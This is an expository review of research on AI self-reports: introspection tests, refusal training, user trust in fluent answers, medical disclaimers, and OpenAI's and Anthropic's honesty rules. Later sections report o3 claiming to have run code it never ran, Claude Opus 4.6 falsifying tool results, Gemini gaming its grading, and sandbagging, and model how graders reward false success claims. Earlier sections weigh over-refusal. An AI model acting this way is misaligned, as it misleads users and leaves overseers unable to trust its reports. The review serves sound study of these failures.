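Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue for a stricter standard. A test of introspection should be impossible to pass using the input alone, and the model should form a representation of its own states, not merely react to them. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large might be right every time, but it would not be introspecting, because it would only be reacting to that number.

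They first re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the input's meaning, one model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common answer. The models had probably been relying on clues in the text, much as Hans relied on clues from his questioner.

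That objection doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment, because the text was the same with and without an injection. But a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual, without detecting that anyone had changed its internal activity. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the models could choose between a changed prompt, an internal change and no change, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of change apart.

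Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the models' internal activity. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack introspection.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a more demanding task. Each prompt contained ten labelled positions. The researchers injected a pattern at one of them or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". As *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out, asking where a change occurred avoids some of the biases of asking whether a change occurred.

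On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. Random patterns of the same size produced results below chance, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. But the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best, and false alarms were common in some conditions. When the positions were labeled with digits in shuffled order, the Llama model named a position in 87% of trials in which nothing had changed.

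Zou and colleagues also traced these reports to two kinds of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one place in a text to another. The 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" helped determine which position it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal activity, the models mostly stopped reporting changes, even if the router heads still carried the location. When the two kinds of heads carried signs of injections at different positions, the models usually named the position carried by the router heads.

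This is good evidence that the reports depended on the models' internal states. It doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, since an anomaly detector could also have a gate and a router. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity can itself be introspection under Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is now partly about what should count as introspection.

These experiments all test whether a model notices an artificial disturbance. That is very different from reporting the ordinary steps of a calculation, which is what someone would need to know how an assistant reached an answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models detect a change far more reliably than they identify what changed.

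AI systems can also fail to report states that affect their behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain state" that changed what a model did and remained detectable where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, only one of their ways of asking produced more reports of the state than comparable control conditions did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

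Training may improve a model's reports about itself, but *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) warns that trained reports may rely on signals that are merely correlated with the state they describe. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a report can be accurate without depending on that state. If a model learned to rely on such a signal, its reports would become inaccurate when the signal was no longer correlated with the state.

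### Training models to decline

It is easier to check a model's report that something is missing from its input. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer questions by default. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses this default and lets it answer. The mechanism can misfire if Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, and Claude may then make something up. Here Claude seems to rely on familiarity as a rough substitute for knowledge.

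Models that describe missing images may never have learned when to decline. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the picture when the answer is predictable from the question. The training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the model never learns what to say about them.

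Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match questions with the right images. They then paired each training question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one from another field. The models had to answer only when they had the right image. The team tested 15 versions of 10 models, some of which were trained more than once. Before training, the models answered as if an unsuitable image supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. Afterward, they did so in 2.9% to 18.1%.

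The improvement depended on the kind of image. These are average results for four training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Image | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Unnecessary refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Using another patient's X-ray is probably one of the more likely mistakes in a hospital, and it is also one of the hardest to catch. This model's rate of unnecessary refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of the correct images.

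Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are unsuitable. If a clinic sent the Qwen model 1,000 questions, 20 of them with an unsuitable image, divided among the three kinds as in the test, the model before training would produce about 9 mirages and refuse about 25 of the 980 questions with the right image. After training, it would produce about 2 mirages and refuse about 145. Training would prevent about 7 invented descriptions but add about 120 refusals. This might be acceptable if a person could quickly look at each refused image, but not if refusals delayed treatment or staff got used to dismissing them.

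Simpler remedies worked less well. Teaching the Qwen model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left its mirage rate at 77%. Instructing it to decline reduced the rate to 7%, but the model then also refused to answer in 38% of cases where it had the right image. An AI judge produced these figures. It counted too many responses as mirages compared with human judges, so the true mirage rates are probably lower both before and after training.

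### Understating abilities

An unnecessary refusal is also a false report. A user who is wrongly told that an image doesn't show what they asked about may give up or look for a better photograph.

A blanket disclaimer such as "I may be wrong" at the end of every answer is true, but it doesn't help the user find the wrong answers. Falsely denying an ability does more harm, as when an assistant that could read medication labels said it couldn't read images. If an attempt has an 80% chance of success, and success gains 1 point while failure loses 1, skipping it gives up 0.60 points on average.

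Training can make a model understate an ability it still has. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection experiments, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A model can also become underconfident during a task. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate its chance of success during tasks, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell about as much on the tasks it completed as on the ones it failed, so the drop didn't help predict which tasks it would fail.

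A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, in which case a low score is no better evidence of its limits than the model's own statement that it lacks the ability.

### What a system's own word can establish

AI systems' reports about themselves come closest to matching their abilities when they describe reliability, provided that someone else keeps the records. With enough past results, a developer can correct or train an assistant's stated confidence so that, on similar tasks, it succeeds about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The correction may fail when the tasks change. It also won't reveal which particular attempt has gone wrong, and no study cited here shows that assistants can identify their failed attempts well. To test this, researchers could have an agent attempt each task many times and check whether its confidence was higher when it succeeded than when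 it failed at the same task. Hathidara did this for simulated household chores, but testing the long jobs that people now give to agents would be more useful.

An AI system can report some of its abilities accurately. Developers can train a model to notice a blank image, and ordinary software can check whether a file arrived. But an assistant's claim that it understands contracts adds little to a test in which someone changes one clause and sees whether the advice changes correctly.

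An AI system's reports about how it produced an output are its least dependable self-reports, though one result is encouraging. Singh and colleagues describe work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. The models could then report those weights accurately. They may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing each decision as they made it, but the difference matters little to a user who only wants a true explanation.

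Researchers could test whether a model accurately reports how it does arithmetic. They could train two copies of a model to add by different methods, without describing either method to them, and then ask each copy how it adds. If both said that they carried the one, they would probably be repeating what people say about addition.

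## What people infer from fluent speech and humanlike form

Even when a system describes itself accurately, users draw their own conclusions from how well it talks, what it has got right so far, and what it looks like. The matching view assumes that these conclusions are often wrong and that designers can correct them by changing these signals. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on online volunteers.

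### From one right answer to the next

Nobody can try everything a general-purpose assistant might do, so people try a few things and guess about the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern in these guesses the human generalisation function. It relates what someone has seen a model get right or wrong to how likely they think it is to answer another question correctly.

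Because people choose which questions to give a model, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one assistant can do only arithmetic. Its user soon realises this and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Another assistant can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a hard problem, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so a third of its answers are wrong.

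To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, in two standard tests. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them. They collected 18,972 responses.

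A small language model trained on these responses predicted fairly well when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change about 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People seemed to gain little confidence that a model could answer a hard question after seeing it answer an easy one, but their confidence dropped considerably after seeing it get the easy one wrong.

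Vafa and colleagues then used the small model as a stand-in for people and compared its expectations with the real performance of eight language models. Each question received the score *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the expected chance of a correct answer. The score is high when people expect a success and get one, or expect a failure and get one. The weight α sets how much the failures count. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) sure that it will be right, so α = 1 means 50% sure and α = 99 means 99% sure. These are the average scores for four of the models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

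| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is weak, because the models' scores for the most cautious user are very close and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. Those scores depend almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and people would have doubted GPT-4's wrong answers only slightly less than Alpaca's. The safer conclusion is that people predicted every model's failures poorly.

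Some of the failures were hard to predict. Llama-2 correctly answered an economics question about how much of their extra income people save, but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

People also seem slow to learn that an AI system's abilities can be this uneven. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect a system's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Malle and colleagues say much the same about people's expectations of robots. People may since have learned more about where assistants fail from years of daily use, so Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey.

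### Long answers and confident ones

AI assistants usually explain their answers, which might help people judge them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

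The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who had sensibly learned that chatbots usually do better would have been overconfident on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

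Further experiments varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations, with a median of 115 words for long ones and 34 for short ones. Participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But longer explanations didn't help them judge which answers were correct. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance. Length therefore raises readers' confidence as a confident tone does, and it may be harder to notice. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

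Adjusting the tone of the explanations also helped. Some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers counted only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

However, participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the answer or asked someone, so this result probably understates the value of an honest "I am not sure".

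### Names, manners and lists of features

Designers can also add signals that have nothing to do with any particular answer. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested two of these on 270 Reddit users in the United States. Participants saw a Reddit discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel built into the page. The panel only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half of each group also saw a box headed "Why this analysis" with a short reason for the output.

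The participants then rated the assistant on several measures, including how much they trusted its ability, its integrity, and its benevolence (whether it had their interests in mind). Those who saw three functions rated it as more multifunctional, but their trust and their ratings of its intelligence did not reliably change. The explanation had no reliable effect on any rating. It seemed to raise trust in the assistant's benevolence slightly, but this result did not hold after correction for the number of tests.

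People who thought the assistant more intelligent also trusted its ability, benevolence and integrity more. After Mao and colleagues accounted for perceived intelligence, people who thought the assistant more like a person trusted its benevolence more, but not its ability or integrity. These ratings came from one survey, so they can't show which judgment caused which. The study was also too small to rule out slight effects. Because the researchers had checked the panel's facts beforehand, the study can't show whether a longer list of features makes people more likely to accept a mistake.

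A much larger experiment with live conversations had a similar result. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with different versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, after telling them it was an AI. The most humanlike version had a first name and a human emoji, wrote in a warm, informal style, asked friendly questions and varied its response times. Participants rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but not significantly more intelligent or competent. A design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another.

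Perceived intelligence may have had little room to rise. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 90% of 1,100 people in ten countries called a chatbot at least somewhat intelligent after about four minutes with it, and 75% called it at least somewhat conscious. When these people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well it understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

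This complicates the advice to remove misleading features, because fluency, unlike a robot's painted eyes, can't be removed without making an assistant useless. The conversations were also short and avoided sensitive subjects, whereas the people in the delusional chat logs had exchanged thousands of messages. A warm manner may well have different effects over months.

### What people think of deceptive robots

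The main evidence on Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception comes from written stories. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave 498 people one of three stories each. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot in a furniture shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, though it can't feel anything. Its colleague tells it to stop and finds someone else to help.

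| Story | Danaher's term | Average approval, from −100 to 100 | Called the robot deceptive | Thought nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dead husband | External state deception | 22.7 | 55% | 79% |
| The hidden camera | Hidden state deception | −74.6 | 73% | 20% |
| The sore robot | Superficial state deception | −39.3 | 55% | 75% |

Participants agreed with Danaher that hiding an ability is worse than faking an inner state, but they judged the faking much more harshly than he does. Most disapproved of the robot's complaints, though those who tried to justify them usually said the robot was bonding with its colleagues.

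*Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, a news article about the study, reports that people tended to blame developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable. This is true mainly of the hidden camera, where 111 of the 161 participants named the owner or manager of the property and only 16 named whoever made or programmed the robot. In the story about the sore robot, three quarters thought nobody but the robot had been deceptive, although somebody must have designed it to complain. These answers don't show who ought to be responsible, but they support Bryson's worry that a robot can draw blame away from the people behind it.

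The stories differ in more than the kind of deception. Secretly filming a guest invades their privacy even when no robot is involved, so the low approval may have little to do with robots hiding their abilities. The robot that pretended to be sore was faking a feeling, and people might react differently to one that faked an ability, such as detecting a fall.

Participants also only read about these deceptions, and they knew from the start that the robot couldn't feel and that the camera was running. But Alex didn't know about the camera and so had no reason to object, and Anita believed the robot and treated it kindly. The study therefore measures what people think of such deceptions once they know the truth, not how often they fall for them. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, Rosero says that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably give a better idea of how people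 perceive them.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A warning is the simplest correction if people misjudge what assistants can do. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025 and counted the answers that included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025. For mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, it fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

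The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure for images doesn't match the rates Sharma and colleagues give for the four models they tested, which average about 10%. Two of the four never gave a disclaimer and one almost never did, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave one for 69% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images.

Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models included advice to consult a professional. Disclaimer rates also vary with the task. GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language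 Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet always gave one for written questions about back pain but never for questions about images. So although the models Sharma and colleagues tested had mostly stopped saying that they weren't doctors, some assistants still warn patients.

### Do disclaimers on everything tell people anything?

One reply is that the lost disclaimers were useless, since blanket warnings don't single out the wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If all 100 carry a disclaimer, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the assistant instead puts the disclaimer on 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones, an answer with a disclaimer has an 8 in 17 chance of being wrong (about 47%), while one without has a 2 in 83 chance (about 2%).

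Real disclaimers seem to be a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo put them on 81% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medicines, presumably more because of the topic than the chance of error. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and its share of potentially harmful answers. Referrals can be more informative. The models that Reis and colleagues tested recommended a doctor for nearly everything, but they were more likely to recommend going immediately when the symptoms were urgent.

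The reply is too strong if it means general warnings have no effect. Someone who thinks an assistant is never wrong can learn from a warning even if it appears on every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), some of the 500 participants saw only a generic disclaimer, while others also read a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by about 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they described the risks in terms of health.

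But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Participants who knew more about AI gained confidence from them, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. Losing confidence may have been an improvement for some people, because among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood language models least were the most confident that they could decide when to rely on a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues measured people's confidence in these decisions but not whether the decisions were good.

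### Showing uncertainty

A more precise warning would show how uncertain each answer is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a chatbot's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the more uncertain words.

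None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate, and all four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for the group that saw no uncertainty. Showing scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the scores, and did fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

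Villavicencio and colleagues used the uncertainty estimates that current methods produce, without selecting good ones. Such estimates are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when developers display unreliable estimates, but not what accurate ones could do. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people can use stated uncertainty when it tracks how likely the answer is to be right.

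How a model words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In earlier work that Villavicencio and colleagues describe, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The more human phrase was the better warning, which is a problem for anyone who wants machines to sound less human.

### Testing the views in daily use

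On the whole, these studies support the matching view as it applies to reliability. People form false expectations from correct answers, long explanations and confident wording. Even the results view's standard is hard to meet when one success leads people to expect others that won't follow. A company that has made its assistant sound sure of everything can't easily correct that impression with a general warning, so if it owes users accuracy, it would have to do more than print one.

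The case for making a system's self-presentation match its abilities is weaker. A friendly name and manner made a chatbot seem more human but not more competent, which somewhat supports people who accept such fictions. But participants in these experiments did not have to decide whether to trust a robot with their safety.

A field study could settle much of this by measuring what people do with an assistant when the outcome matters to them. A company could randomly assign volunteers to different versions of its assistant for three months. All the versions would use the same model, but some would have a humanlike name and manner and others plain ones. Within each group, half the users would see the usual wording and half wording matched to the assistant's past success on similar tasks. Independent experts would grade a sample of the answers, and the researchers would record which ones users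 acted on without checking.

Studies of wording matched to a system's abilities would need to count separately how often users act on right and wrong answers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, users of the usual version act on 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 720 of the 900 right ones. A warning that only lowered trust might cut both numbers by a quarter, to 45 and 540. Users would avoid 15 mistakes but check or discard another 180 good answers. If matched wording led users to act on only 30 wrong answers but still on 720 right ones, it would have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

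The researchers would also record which new tasks people gave the assistant. If people using the humanlike version gave it more tasks that it couldn't do, its manner would be misleading them about its abilities, as the matching view predicts. If only the wording made a difference, the results view would be right that the name and manner are harmless in themselves.

Robots would need a similar trial in people's homes. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study that followed older adults over time, offers a partial model. When interviewers asked whether the robot was emotionally deceptive, 21% of participants said it was, and all of them were at least moderately attached to it. Recognising the deception evidently hadn't prevented attachment. A study of abilities would have to watch for behaviour that shows what people think the robot can do, as when the visitor held a note up to its painted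 eyes. Falls are too dangerous for researchers to wait and see what happens, but they could ask each owner in the first week whether she still wears her fall alarm, and tell her at once if the robot can't replace it.

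## What companies ask of their models, and what the models do

The companies that train AI assistants can influence how those assistants describe themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long, published documents about how each company's models should behave, and both include rules about honesty.

### The written rules

In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On October 29 it reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026)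 found the new edition similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI (2025) gave detailed rules on honesty in the edition of October 2025. They compare with Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 as follows:

| Subject | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 | Match demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Mention it whenever it would or should affect what the user does | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has | Reliability |
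| Actions | Be forthright about actions and their side effects | Be honest about what the model did and didn't do | Method |
| Reasoning | Users see a summary at most | Reasoning should reflect what really leads to the answer | Method, in Anthropic's rule |
| Human traits | Don't pretend to be human or have feelings | Never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | Faculties |
| Personas | A developer may have the model conceal what it is built on | The model may use another name but may not deny being Claude | Reliability, indirectly |

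Personas affect reliability because someone who knows which model is behind a product can look up its test results.

OpenAI's rule on uncertainty resembles the maxim of Consideration, under which a speaker should consider what is at stake for the listener. The 2025 edition also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

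When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, which this ranking doesn't specify. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −4 and −10 points. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a confident answer is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average and a hedged one 8*p* − 4(1 − *p*). The model should answer confidently when *p* is above 75%, hedge when it is between 33% and 75%, and decline when it is lower.

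If a mistake could lead to a tenant losing her home, a hedged wrong answer might be worth −20 instead, and an unhedged one −100. The model should then decline if it is less than 71% sure, and hedge if it is between 71% and about 98% sure. A model that gets 95% of such questions right should therefore hedge.

The 2025 edition tells models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think", and to give percentages only when asked. This makes the rule harder to check than if models gave figures such as "70%", because a tester has to decide what success rate "I think" implies before comparing it with the results.

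Models also have to avoid excessive hedging and reminders that they are AI. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised fewer unnecessary caveats as one benefit of an update to GPT-5.3 Instant. Cutting blanket warnings is reasonable because they do little to help users find wrong answers, but a company that cuts warnings because they annoy users could easily remove useful ones too.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the latest edition of the Model Spec drops most of its detailed style rules, leaving style to depend more on users' preferences. But length and tone also affect how much people trust an answer. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed "love humanity" as though it were a matter of style. In the 2025 edition, the "love humanity" section contained the rule against pretending to be human or to have feelings.

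The rules require more caution about abilities that nobody knows how to test for. Under the 2025 edition, a model asked whether it is conscious should say that the question is open, and should neither claim nor deny consciousness.

### Permitted falsehoods

OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user-level rule applies unless a developer or user explicitly overrides it, while context can also override a guideline. In the 2025 edition, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline.

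One example in that edition is Fred, a bot that a company has built on GPT-4. The company doesn't want users to know this, so it tells the bot to say it doesn't know or to deflect the question. When a user asks whether it is powered by GPT-4, the approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The bot has just been told the answer, so this is a false statement about its own knowledge. OpenAI adds that misleading people this way may break its usage policies, which moves the responsibility from the model to the developer. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model could refuse to say what it was built on but couldn't mislead the user about it.

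OpenAI also treats revealing confidential information as worse than lying. In another example, a confidential instruction forbids the word "delve". When a user quotes part of the instruction and asks whether the model has seen it recently, the approved answer is "NO".

These exceptions are narrow, and OpenAI expects the confidentiality cases to be extremely rare. Still, a user can't tell from a denial alone whether one applies.

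A reply that is harmless in one conversation can also be a false claim in another. When a user jokes that the model is their favourite AI and asks it not to tell the others, the 2025 edition gives "Your secret's safe with me!" as an acceptable reply. If the user were confessing to a crime, the same reply would promise confidentiality that the model can't guarantee. Moore and colleagues counted such promises as misrepresentations of capability in their study of delusional conversations.

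### Work that never happened

The rule on reporting actions is the easiest to state, but models have broken it. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation it said it had done so on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

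In another case, a user asked for a random prime number. The model supplied a very long number and falsely said it had used a program to generate and test it. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model defended that claim by inventing a copying mistake and a reason why it could no longer recover the real prime.

Transluce searched for such conversations, partly by having another AI model try to provoke them, so its findings can't show how often ordinary users encountered them. It suggested several possible causes. One is that training rewards a model for right answers but not for admitting that it can't produce one. Another is that o3 lost access to its earlier reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached its previous answer, it may have made up a plausible account.

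OpenAI published rates for several kinds of deception when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks, including impossible ones | 47.4% | 16.5% |
| Confident answers about images that OpenAI had removed | 86.7% | 9.0% |
| Deception flagged in replies typical of real ChatGPT use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The improvement is large, but the rate for missing images depends heavily on the test. Asadi and colleagues later used different questions and found an average rate above 60% across a group of models that included GPT-5. OpenAI has since removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so none of these figures describes its current models.

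Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report from February 2026, says the model occasionally falsified a tool's result when the tool failed or returned something unexpected. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training.

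These results can't be used to rank the companies because they come from different tests. A fairer comparison would give every model the same 200 tasks, half of them impossible because a file or tool was missing. Testers would count how often each model claimed to have finished an impossible task and how often it gave up on a possible one. Without the second count, a model could get a perfect score by always saying it had failed.

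### Checking models against their makers' rules

*SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated way to check whether models follow their makers' published rules. A program splits a company's document into separate statements about behaviour and generates prompts that test each one. The company's model answers the prompts, and another of the company's models judges whether the answers comply.

Using the company's own model as the judge sets a low but reasonable standard, since the company can hardly object when that model finds that its rules have been broken. The study tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

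OpenAI has also tested how well its own models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Model Spec, so a model's score could rise because it handles political questions better, even if it makes just as many false claims about its work.

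OpenAI doesn't claim that its models fully comply with its Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a target, and Cornelißen notes that the October edition still says production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A judge that reads only the answers is especially weak at checking a model's reports of its own work. If a coding assistant writes, "I fixed the bug and all 40 tests pass," a judge would probably approve the sentence because it is clear, relevant and suitably confident. To find out whether it is honest, the judge would need the log of commands the assistant ran. Methods like SpecEval therefore seem better suited to rules about wording, such as the ban on pretending to be human, than to rules about actions.

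### Why training can reward a false report

The same weakness matters more in training, because the grader's scores shape what the model learns. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and can complete 60 of them. The grader receives only the model's final reports. It gives 1 point for a convincing report of finished work, 0.2 for an honest admission of failure, and nothing for a false claim that it detects.

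Suppose a model succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks. It earns 1 point for each success, 0.2 for each failure it admits, and 1 for each failure it passes off as a success, or 0 if it is caught. If it always reports honestly, it earns 60 + 40 × 0.2 = 68 points. If it claims success every time and is caught on 10 of its 40 false claims, it earns 60 + 30 = 90. Training on this score would push the model towards always claiming success, even if nobody wanted it to lie.

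The model would score higher by being honest only if the grader caught more than 32 of the 40 false claims. But if the model also lost 3 points for each false claim caught, catching 9 would be enough. A company could therefore inspect a sample of the actual work and penalise false reports heavily, instead of checking everything. This works only if the inspections are accurate, since heavily penalising true reports would teach the model to deny its successes.

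OpenAI tried a related remedy with GPT-5. It trained the model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because a web browser was broken, and rewarded it for reporting this. The trainers had broken the tools, so they knew which claims of success were false. This method can't cover every kind of failure, because a model may learn to recognise a broken browser and still miss a bug in code it reports as finished.

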